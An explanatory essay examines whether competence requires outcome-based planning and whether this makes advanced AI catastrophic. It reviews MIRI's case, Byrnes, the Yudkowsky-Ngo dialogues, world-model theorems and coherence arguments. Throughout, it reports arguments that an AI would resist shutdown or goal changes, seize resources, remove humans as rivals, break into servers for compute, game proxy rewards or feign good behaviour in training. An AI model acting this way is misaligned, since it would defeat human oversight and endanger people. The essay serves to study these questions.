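# Does competence require consequentialist planning, and does that make advanced AI catastrophic?

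## What consequentialist planning is, and the argument in outline

Consequentialist planning means choosing actions for their expected outcomes. A chess program does this when it looks several moves ahead and plays the move that leads to the best position, and so does a traveller who leaves early because snow is forecast. According to one argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), an AI system would have to plan this way to do hard things in the world, such as running a company for years or founding a new branch of science. The argument concludes that such a system would by default pursue its goals ruthlessly, until people lost control of it and perhaps died as a result. The main reply is that capable systems do plan, but their training data and methods still determine what they plan for.

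A planner of this kind needs some candidate actions, a *world model* (an internal means of predicting what will follow from an action) and a way of scoring outcomes. An outcome is a *world state*, meaning a complete description of how things are at one time, or a run of such states. In the simplest formal version the planner works out, for each candidate action a,

score(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability the world model gives to o if the system does a, and V(o) is the value the planner puts on o. It then takes the action with the highest score. Real planners cut corners everywhere. They consider a handful of actions, look a few steps ahead and guess at the values, and they still count as planners so long as the forecast decides between the actions.

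The word "consequentialist" comes from moral philosophy, where consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Consequentialist planning involves no view about rightness. A burglar who picks the house most likely to be empty is planning by outcomes, and so is someone who thinks promises must always be kept and looks for the quickest way to keep one. A planner can also follow rules, for example by rejecting every option that involves a lie and then scoring the rest.

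It is harder to tell whether something is planning or merely getting results. In a series of online dialogues with fellow AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky offered a rough test. If a person gets food in one environment and gets it again in a different one, something inside them must be searching, in effect, for movements that end in food. A cat that catches mice in different environments also passes. Yet Yudkowsky granted that much of a cat's skill may consist of patterns tuned by past successes and failures, which the cat looks up without any search when it pounces. The definition above is narrower than this test and covers the cat only to the extent that the cat forecasts.

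### A meeting next Thursday

Suppose Dana asks an AI assistant to make sure she gets to a meeting at ten next Thursday, in a city two hours away. The assistant can read her calendar and mail and book travel. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that determines what it does based on what it observes. Very different policies could get Dana to the meeting.

One is a fixed routine, in which the assistant enters the meeting in the calendar and sends reminders on Wednesday evening and at seven the next morning. It sends the same reminders even if the railway announces a strike. The programmer may well have picked this routine because reminders get people to meetings, but in that case the programmer did the planning and the software does none.

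An assistant could instead have a *task-bound goal*, which the prompt or situation sets and which ends with the task. This assistant checks the trains, learns of the strike, compares a coach with a hire car and books whichever is more likely to get Dana there by ten. Until she arrives, the goal gives it some reason to avoid interference, since a planner that scored outcomes only by whether she arrived would rate its own shutdown on Wednesday night as a bad outcome. The assistant has nothing left to do once she is in the room, so the goal gives it no reason to do anything about Friday.

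A *standing goal* is a preference about the world that stays the same across tasks and concerns more than any single task. Suppose an accident of training led the assistant to score outcomes by how punctual Dana is over the years. It would book the same coach, but it would also have reason to decline late dinners on her behalf, keep her calendar password after she stopped needing help, and talk her out of switching to a more relaxed assistant.

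On a Thursday when the trains run, Dana could not tell these assistants apart, because with any of them she gets her reminder and arrives on time. Much of the dispute stems from this difficulty, because developers mostly judge AI systems by their behaviour in ordinary conditions, and that behaviour is consistent with several kinds of goal, or with no goal at all.

### How a language model acquires its behaviour

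Most of today's AI assistants are language models, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The network can then generate text by writing the continuation it predicts. Pretraining is a form of *imitation learning*, because the network learns to produce what people wrote in the same context, including their plans and the reasons they gave for them.

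*Character training* comes afterwards and is meant to give the model stable values and manners. In a typical recipe the developer writes a description of the character, has the model answer many prompts with that description in view, and then trains it on the answers. The method leans on pretraining, as Byrnes (2026), in the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, pointed out with a thought experiment. If everybody on the internet who promised to be honest had immediately lied, then a model trained on the sentence "I will be honest" would come out lying. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in every capacity.)

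In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called a reward, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. For a coding task, the score may depend on whether the program passes its tests; in reinforcement learning from human feedback, it reflects what human raters approve of. Either way, the developer optimises a *proxy objective*, something measurable that stands in for what the developer wants. If the developer of Dana's assistant scored practice runs by whether the calendar showed her as present, forging the entry would score as well as booking the coach.

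People disagree about how much each stage of training contributes. Byrnes attributes the abilities of language models almost entirely to pretraining, but a commenter on the same post objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. This matters for the argument because a model that learns by imitation picks up human habits along with human skills, while reinforcement learning selects only for a high score.

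### The four links

The argument runs as follows.

1. A system that can achieve hard things in the world must plan over outcomes.
2. A system that plans over outcomes to that degree will have standing goals.
3. Those goals will not be the ones its developers intended.
4. An agent with such goals will seek power, to a degree that is catastrophic for people.

The argument works only if all four links hold. Someone who gives each link an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the probability of catastrophe by this route at about 41 per cent.

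The fullest current statement of the whole case is *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has worked on the subject for two decades. MIRI put the text on its website in February 2025 and on the forum LessWrong that August. *The Problem* starts from the premise that AI progress will not stop at the human level of ability, and then treats links 1 and 2 almost as one. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". Because the world keeps disrupting plans, a system that finishes long and complicated work must have both a general skill at getting around obstacles and a disposition to keep going. In MIRI's view, this does not require feelings or human-like desires. Its main example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which changes its tactics as soon as an opponent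 blocks them and always keeps playing to win.

MIRI then argues that people can become obstacles to an AI system's goal. Trying to change the goal or switch the system off makes it less likely to achieve that goal, and the skills it uses to get around other obstacles will apply here too. How far this argument extends depends on how long the goal lasts. Stockfish, for example, is extremely tenacious, but its goal ends at checkmate.

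The reply from training data first applies at link 2. Language models learn to plan from the writing of people, who mostly plan for limited ends. Booking a coach for Thursday, for example, doesn't give a person a lifelong goal of being punctual. A model might likewise learn to plan for goals that come from a request and lapse when the job is done. *AI agents have contextual utility functions* defends a view of this sort, treating the picture of an agent that always wants the same thing as a built-in assumption that is probably false.

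MIRI's case for link 3 rests on how developers make modern AI. They design a learning algorithm, which then grows a network whose inner workings nobody can confidently read. MIRI distinguishes *outer alignment*, the problem of picking the right goal to train for, from *inner alignment*, the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system, which it regards as more basic. It compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced creatures with a taste for sugar and fat, a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 paper that MIRI cites as its own, describes the difficulty in terms of behaviour, which leaves many features of a goal open, as it did on Dana's uneventful Thursday.

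The reply from training data also applies even if a model does end up with standing goals. Pretraining has already given the model detailed notions of honesty, kindness and restraint, and character training may be able to make it plan by them. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's post thought that such training, if continued alongside the rest, would more likely than not produce planning agents with decent characters, but was less confident about superintelligent ones. MIRI answers that this kind of training works on local behaviour, much as a tiger can learn not to eat its trainer without coming to share the trainer's wish to live.

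Link 4 draws on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. MIRI lists several ways in which that would kill people. An AI system might use up the matter and energy that human life depends on, remove humans as possible rivals because they could build a second superintelligence, or make the planet uninhabitable with the waste heat of its own industry. MIRI argues that the AI would win a conflict because it would think so much faster than people. A nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten thousand times faster than people would get through about two hundred years of thought in a week. Without an aggressive policy response, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%", so MIRI ends by calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

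### Origins, defenders and doubters

The parts of the argument predate language models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would tend to improve itself, protect its goals from change, protect itself from harm and acquire resources, unless its designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom (2012) gave the reasoning its standard philosophical form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He took intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argued for the "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. He also argued for instrumental convergence, crediting Omohundro with the underlying idea but objecting to the word "drive", since people generally file their tax returns but nobody would say they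 have a drive to do so. The 2021 dialogues shifted attention to the earlier steps in the argument. Ngo suggested that AI might come to understand the world far better than people do while remaining much less of an agent, and asked about a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky allowed that such a system might be somewhat safer, but replied that anyone could give it the real situation as its hypothetical, and it would then be dangerous without any internal change.

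MIRI and Byrnes both hold the strong conclusion. Byrnes argues that great achievements are very unlikely to happen by chance, but accepts much of the reply for present-day language models, because they imitate people and people are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes expects ruthlessness from later systems that can go far beyond anything in human data. In a sketch that Byrnes admits is a caricature, people with this outlook regard a 50 per cent chance of human survival as wildly optimistic. A larger group, which Byrnes loosely associates with the effective altruism movement and with employees of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction between 5 and 50 per cent and does not expect ruthless superintelligence by default.

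Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the doubters, although his January 2026 essay was a 20,000-word warning about AI's imminent risks, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In a passage quoted in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of the essay, Amodei objects to the hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", because it does not match what Anthropic sees in practice. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* raises a different doubt. It expects future AI to be goal-directed, in the sense of being coherent and flexible, but argues that two well-known takeover stories need the further assumption of consequentialist planning. In one story, a model behaves well during training to serve some other aim, and in the other, it maximises its reward.

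*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* objects more formally that the argument discards the most useful information about an AI system when it places the system in a broad category. For example, a system that builds football stadiums must do many things that look goal-directed. One could therefore classify it as a goal-directed agent and conclude that it would remove anyone in its way, because such agents in general would. The post compares this to reasoning that an acquaintance's number of children is a whole number below some enormous limit, that most such numbers exceed a million, and that the acquaintance therefore probably has over a million children.

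A commenter replied that if 99 per cent of goal-directed agents would seek power, but only half of the systems that do long tasks would, then those systems can make up at most 2 per cent of goal-directed agents. The commenter found that hard to believe, since such systems are the standard example of goal-directed agents. The critic answered that the systems which complete any particular long task are a tiny fraction of the agents the convergence thesis is about, so they easily fall within the 2 per cent limit. The commenter had earlier objected to the example of building a stadium, because that task ends, whereas an AI system that wanted to run a stadium for maximum income would have no stopping point.

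## Why competence seems to require choosing actions by their results

The first step in the argument is to infer how a system chooses its actions from what it can accomplish. Byrnes defends this step in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* by asking how an AI could found, staff and grow innovative companies for years without help, or invent a new scientific paradigm. Random action would practically never produce either. Suppose that building a company takes a hundred decisions in a row, and that one option in ten is good enough each time. A founder who chose at random would succeed about once in 10^100 attempts. So if an AI succeeds, something other than chance must explain how it found the right actions.

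Byrnes claims that only two explanations of competence work in practice. One is search, in which the system has what amount to desires about outcomes and looks for actions that will fulfil them. Reinforcement learning agents and planning algorithms work like this, and Byrnes stresses that researchers designed both to maximise an objective by any means available. The other is imitation learning from people.

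This description of search goes beyond what the improbability argument supports. The long odds show that something selected the actions for their results, but not that the system itself did the selecting, or that the selection served a desire of its own, let alone a lasting one. Byrnes also expects powerful search to harden any objective people give it, so that "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". That is a separate claim about goals, and the odds against founding a company by chance are not evidence for it.

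### A search whose results get scored

In the 2021 dialogues, Yudkowsky described much the same search, with one function to work out results and another to score them. Later in his exchange with Ngo, he tried to remove anything mental from this picture, using the example of a broken time machine that emits whatever signals will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts or wishes, but it may emit signals that kill its builders if killing them would lead to more paperclips. The danger comes from how the world works rather than from the machine's psychology.

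Ngo asked why a system couldn't plan without consequentialism, just as the visual cortex recognises objects without it. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a path through time to an outcome, and finding a good one is consequentialist work whatever system does it. On this view, link 1 is close to true by definition for any task whose product is a plan. But link 1 is then a claim about tasks, and one can infer little from it about the system that does the task, such as whether it would act on the plan or only write it down.

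Yudkowsky also argued that fixed rules cannot replace search, because the world is so complicated that even a simple goal calls for complicated behaviour. A rulebook that got the same results as search would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that", and somebody would have to work them all out beforehand. Ngo accepted the point. Scientific work adds a more specific reason, because a scientist designing experiments has to search for set-ups whose consequences would tell one hypothesis from another.

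A system has less need to plan in the world when it does mathematics. Ngo thought that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about real-world outcomes. This was possible under Yudkowsky's model of intelligence. A program might store a vast number of fairly shallow patterns from past proofs, guided by an outer search, and still not be an agent. So even a strong defender of link 1 limits it to certain kinds of competence, and it applies best where success depends on how the world will respond.

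### Other explanations

Several readers of Byrnes's post asked why there should be only two explanations. Byrnes conceded a third, conventional programming, but doubted that it could lead to superintelligence. He reasoned that if another broad approach plausibly could, many people would already be working on it. This argument is decent evidence about which methods people use, but weaker evidence about what other methods are possible.

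One reader suggested two more possibilities. A model could think at length, train on its best outputs, and repeat the process from a higher starting point. Or engineers could place language models inside a scaffold, a larger program that divides up the work and passes results along. Byrnes replied that with repeated self-training, mistakes would get into the training data and build up each round until the model became worse. He thought a scaffold would be limited by the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. For example, he doubted that a model trained only on text from before linear algebra could answer hard questions in the subject if everything it knew about matrices, determinants and eigenvectors had to come from the context window.

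These replies concern how far the methods can go. Byrnes is considering open-ended progress over centuries with no human input, which is a very high standard. Both methods may fall short of it and still explain a good deal. There are more than two candidate explanations for competence at running one company.

Search and imitation also overlap, because many of the people a model imitates are planning. A network that learns to predict the next step in an engineer's reasoning may do so by learning to reason about consequences. One of Byrnes's readers similarly argued that a language model further trained with reinforcement learning might become a consequentialist with human-like goals. Byrnes expects further learning to dilute whatever is human-like in it, but that is a claim about what happens later. We can know that a system learned a skill by imitation without knowing how it chooses its actions.

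The search can also happen before the system acts. Another reader pointed out that natural selection is a slow kind of learning from consequences, yielding at most a few bits of information per lifetime. A newborn animal can flinch from a shadow without foreseeing anything, because earlier animals that didn't flinch were more likely to die. Similarly, the programmer who chose the reminder routine for Dana had already done the search, so the software didn't need to.

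Byrnes suggested that one sign a model has gone beyond imitation would be results that the pretrained model alone would produce with astronomically low probability, such as 10^-100, however cleverly one sampled from it. This turns the argument from improbability into something researchers can measure. In February 2026, Byrnes pointed to several papers that played down what reinforcement learning adds.

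### A theorem about capable agents

Planning needs a world model, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that agents cannot become general without learning one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could arise from loops of perception and action without any internal representation of the surroundings. Many successful agents since then have been "model-free", meaning they learn what to do without any component built to predict what will happen, but the 2025 proof implies that they too must learn to predict if they are to become general.

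The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a constant probability P. The agent can see which state it is in and can reach every state from every other. A goal is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals combine into sequences and either-or choices. For instance, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *goal depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

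The agent is *goal-conditioned*, meaning its policy takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its *failure rate* δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, it must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The definition doesn't specify how the agent works or how it was trained.

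From the policy of any such agent, one can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event as uncertain as a coin toss, with P = 0.5, the bound comes to the following.

| Goal depth n | Error bound, δ = 0.1 | Error bound, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.022 |

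With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, for instance, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the square root of 0.5/90 is about 0.075. A hundredfold increase in depth cuts the error tenfold. The right-hand column shows that even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode accurate predictions if it keeps up that rate over very long sequences. (The 0.71 in the top row is worthless, since a blind guess of one half is never off by more than 0.5.)

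The bound is much looser, relative to an event's probability, when the event is rare. If P is one in a thousand, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error can be nearly 0.005, almost five times P. An agent can therefore be quite capable and still know almost nothing about unlikely accidents.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a robot can pull a stiff drawer, and an experimenter wants to know the probability that it opens. The experimenter tells the robot to pull the drawer a hundred times and get one of two results. Either the drawer opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. The robot must commit to one result with its first action, say by pressing a left or right button. It can't influence whether the drawer opens, so its best strategy is to choose the more likely result. The experimenter then repeats the question with 31, 32 and so on. If the robot switches its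 choice at about 70, the drawer opens on roughly 70 per cent of pulls. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, but it can't be far off without exceeding the limit on its failure rate.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random movement through it, using longer records to produce more competent agents. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank at about the same rate as the theorem's bound, in proportion to 1/√n. This is encouraging for the general idea, though a business is far more complex than an environment with 20 states.

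The result does not apply to *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect myopic agent need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. An agent with one attempt to get through either of two doors needs to know only which door opens more often, not how often each one opens. Predictions become necessary once an agent has several subgoals to reach over several steps, as a company founder does.

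### Hidden states, random choices and patchy knowledge

Real agents seldom see everything, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because otherwise an agent could toss a fair coin between the two bets every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that a smaller range of goals, each with only two alternatives, is enough, and that the error then shrinks faster for agents without random choice, in proportion to log n / n.

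Strangely, though, the result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals in the proof refer to the true states. An agent can achieve them by placing its bet and then wandering at random until it has visited the right place often enough, and it may never know that it has succeeded. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent in such a world could be optimal and know nothing about the true states. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for slowness could also undo the result, since wandering takes time.

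Another difficulty is the requirement that an agent be competent at every goal up to a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that for any failure rate below 100 per cent, an imperfect agent that acts only on its present state and goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They propose testing competence at particular transitions instead. Many web tasks, for example, depend on a single step such as logging in or submitting an order, and an agent can succeed at them while being completely wrong about other things.

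For a transition that passes their test, Lu and colleagues bound the error by

(1 / (2(n + 1))) × (1 / (1 − 2δ)) + (δ / (1 − 2δ)) × P(1 − P)

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives a bound of about 0.037 at n = 101, half of what the original theorem allows. But the second term does not depend on n, so at n = 10,001 the bound is still 0.031, about four times the original. The guarantee is therefore better than the original for goals of moderate depth but worse for very deep ones. It also requires the tester to already know the true probability, because the procedure compares its estimate with that value. This supports a more modest claim than the original paper's title suggests, namely that a competent agent encodes accurate predictions about the parts of the world its success depends on, but may be badly wrong about the rest.

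### From prediction to planning

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they proved the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. "World model" is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly. The theorem concerns this implicit kind. An outsider who queries the agent cleverly enough can work out the probabilities, but it doesn't follow that the agent ever uses them to compare courses of action.

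A giant table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem without planning. But as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical memory could hold an entry for each. A real system that handles all of them has to compute its answers, and the obvious way to do so is to forecast the results of actions. This is a good reason to infer planning from prediction, but it comes from limits on storage rather than from the theorem. The original proof uses only about n goals, which a table could easily hold.

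The theorem supports link 1, with a gap that the argument from storage partly fills. It does not support link 2, because the experimenter supplies each goal and the agent has to adopt it at once and drop it when the next one comes. The version of Dana's assistant that compares coaches and hire cars because she asked it to would fit the definition well. An assistant with an overriding wish of its own would fit less well, since it would tend to do badly on requests that conflicted with that wish.

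### Planning inside trained networks

Researchers test whether a network uses its predictions by examining its internal activity. A common method begins with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from that activity, such as the position of a piece on a board. A successful probe proves little by itself, because the probe may compute part of the answer. Researchers therefore alter the activity to encode a different fact and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

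Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Nobody had given the agent a world model or a planning procedure. The researchers trained probes to predict, from the network's activity, the direction in which the agent would next step onto each square and next push a box off it. The probes recovered whole routes before the agent had moved along them. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network revised those that would not work. When the researchers wrote a different route into the network's activity, the agent usually followed it. The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first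 move.

This is about as direct as evidence of learned planning gets. It comes from a small agent that its designers trained to win a game with fixed rules. The agent's goal came from that training, and its plan did not extend beyond the level it was playing.

Language models are a less obvious case because they produce text one fragment at a time. Ngo raised a related puzzle in 2021. Someone who writes a poem line by line may look only a few words ahead and still produce a highly polished poem, so it is unclear how much they planned. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a version of this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They had expected the model to improvise until the end of the second line and only then look for a rhyme.

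Instead, the researchers found that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Without intervention, the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted a feature for "green", it steered the sentence towards "green". The choice of final word shaped the words before it, as one would expect of a plan. The model had learned this largely from predicting human text, which is good evidence that imitation can produce planning. However, the plan covered a single line of verse, and researchers cannot yet assume that longer projects work the same way.

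### Stored plans and fresh plans

In an unfinished dialogue on the Alignment Forum, Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss where capable AI will fall on a range from memorised behaviour to planning. Gillen places a program that repeats a memorised sequence of actions at one end. At the other end is an algorithm that chooses every action by reasoning backwards from the desired outcome to the action most likely to bring it about. Systems in between have memorised patterns of varying abstraction. The more abstract the patterns, the further a situation can differ from anything in training before the system fails.

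Their test case is an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning research project. Both accept that it would have to set subgoals, test its ideas and revise its plans. They disagree about whether it would also think of breaking into a server when it ran short of computing power.

mattmacdermott doubts that planning comes on a single dial. A system might choose its chess moves by looking ahead and its jokes by repeating ones it has heard, with no regard for their effect. It might also know perfectly well how to break into a server without that knowledge ever entering into its planning. Today's methods, in mattmacdermott's view, improve a system largely by storing the results of more and more useful computation. A chess program with excellent learned judgements of positions beats one with crude judgements, and it looks more single-minded in doing so, yet the two may run the same search.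 By analogy, a research AI could become much more competent without planning about more things.

Gillen answers that research consists largely of noticing that one lacks something and going to get it. An AI that could do original work would have practised this in thousands of different settings, and would probably do the same when it lacked computing power. Gillen adds that any truly novel six-month project would have more than ten parts that are less like the training data than the raid on the server is. mattmacdermott had no refutation, but thought that the way a network learns still matters a great deal. Some language models could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify her son when given her name. If a planner can recall stored facts in only one direction, it may have odd blind spots.

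Gillen's argument seems too strong if meant to cover every kind of knowledge, but it is persuasive about obstacles that come up in ordinary work. A stored plan is least useful when something unforeseen blocks it. Gillen calls the ability to keep going in such cases "robust planning" and counts any algorithm that has it as consequentialist. Testing for it requires trying many different obstacles and knowing enough about the system's training to rule out a memorised response.

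### Competence spread over many services

Link 1 also assumes that competence belongs to one system. Eric Drexler questioned this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposes that AI could surpass people in every field as a collection of services. Each would do a bounded job, such as translating a text, designing a circuit or comparing plans, and other services would develop new ones. Much of the searching that explains achievements as improbable as a new science would happen inside these services, but no service would need a goal that covered the whole.

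Dana could get to her meeting using three separate services. One would report the strike, another would rank the coaches and hire cars, and a third would book whichever she chose. The ranking would involve planning, but the goal of arriving by ten would still be Dana's.

Some work is hard to divide this way. Ngo thought that a chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods far more than a mathematician does. Byrnes gives an example from mathematics itself, in which capable adults from a century before linear algebra take turns working for one hour each and leave notes for the next person. Byrnes thinks they would never invent the subject, no matter how many people took part or how good their notes were, because absorbing the concepts needed for the next step takes more than an hour.

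Services connected into one system could pass Yudkowsky's test of reaching the same result from different starting points, even though no component would pass it alone. The system would pass if, for example, it kept a company growing through strikes, lawsuits and recessions with nobody in charge. Drexler's model is safer to the extent that people continue to set the goals and approve the plans. Byrnes expects strong pressure against keeping people in those roles, and estimates a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AI that can go out and figure things out entirely by itself.

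## Whether consistent choices imply a utility function over world states

In the world-model theorem, the experimenter chooses every goal. Another argument tries to derive goals from competence. Its premises are that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited, and that a sufficiently advanced AI system would not leave itself open to exploitation. The conclusion is that the system's choices will look like those of an agent that maximises expected utility. A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, like V in the planner's formula, and expected utility is the score that the formula yields. If this argument worked, it would establish much of link 2.

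According to what AI safety researchers call the coherence argument, consistent choices imply a utility function. They had been discussing the argument for about fifteen years when the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked it in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley traces it to a 2007 paper by Omohundro and notes that people who use it typically go on to predict agents that gather resources and resist being shut down.

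### Three coins a round

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one coin to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A and 30 coins. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a coin, and it accepts. It then pays a coin to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It now has A again and 27 coins. After ten rounds of these trades, it has A and no coins.

Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. It could have refused every trade and kept both A and the 30 coins. An agent that ranked the three items from best to worst would pay to move up the ranking but never to move down, so this trader could not keep taking its coins.

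A utility function must represent more than a ranking of outcomes, because agents also have to choose between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over *lotteries*, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each, fit expected utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
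- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. The agent with the 30 coins breaks this axiom.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 50 per cent chance of X to a 50 per cent chance of Y when the other half of each lottery is the same. This holds for any other probability above zero too.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.

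Given these axioms, we can work out an agent's utilities from its choices. Suppose Dana's assistant ranks her arriving at the meeting on time first, joining by video second, and missing it last. We can assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the assistant is indifferent between the video call and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of her arriving on time and a 30 per cent chance of her missing the meeting, the video call has a utility of 0.7. A coach with an 80 per cent chance of getting her there on time and a 20 per cent chance of making her miss the meeting has an expected utility of 0.8, so the assistant books the coach.

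### What the theorems cover

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. It doesn't show that violating the axioms leaves an agent open to exploitation, and Thornley found that the same is true of the other results people had cited as coherence theorems. Anyone who wants to show that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms must therefore bring in money pumps as a separate argument.

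Two of them, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, likewise show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. "Dutch book" arguments do involve exploitation, but they concern beliefs. Someone who gives rain a 60 per cent chance and no rain a 60 per cent chance will pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one of which pays a dollar if it rains and the other a dollar if it doesn't. That person spends $1.20 to collect $1. This shows that probabilities must add up, but not what anyone should want. The Complete Class Theorem comes closest, because it shows that a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities. However, it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

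In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume the fourth axiom, that preferences are complete.

### An egg and a wedding album

Thornley argues that completeness is a substantive assumption, even though an agent that has to choose will choose something. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take the first pot as soon as it contains eleven. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second way of lacking a preference a *preferential gap*. Completeness allows indifference but rules out preferential gaps.

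A trader can try to exploit the gap. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of the others. It starts with A, and the trader offers to swap it for B. Since the agent doesn't prefer A to B, it may accept. The trader then offers A− for B, and since the agent doesn't prefer B to A− either, it may accept again. If it makes both trades, it has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

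The agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It gave up the egg with the dollar, so it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred the egg alone to the album.

Thornley proves that the rule never forces the agent to act against a preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between B and C. Suppose also that the rule forbids B because B is worse than A, and that C is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Both options at the second stage are then worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A and never faced this choice.

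An agent that follows the rule is safe from every money pump for completeness, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not apply to it. A ranking of final possessions is also not enough to predict its choices, because they depend on what it has turned down before. It refuses the egg alone if it once turned down the egg with a dollar, but might accept it otherwise.

### A utility function for any behaviour

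Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had made a different objection in 2018, that even if advanced AI must maximise some utility function, this may not tell us anything about its behaviour. As Byrnes (2021) summarises the argument in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, if an agent's preferences can be about entire histories of the universe, then any behaviour is compatible with satisfying them perfectly.

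The proof takes one line. Let h be the history so far, let a be an action, and let π(h) be what the agent's policy does after that history. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

and add up the points over time. The agent scores a point at every step, and no other policy can do better. This works for a robot that twitches according to a list of random numbers, and for the routine that sends Dana two reminders. The routine scores two points out of two whether or not there is a rail strike.

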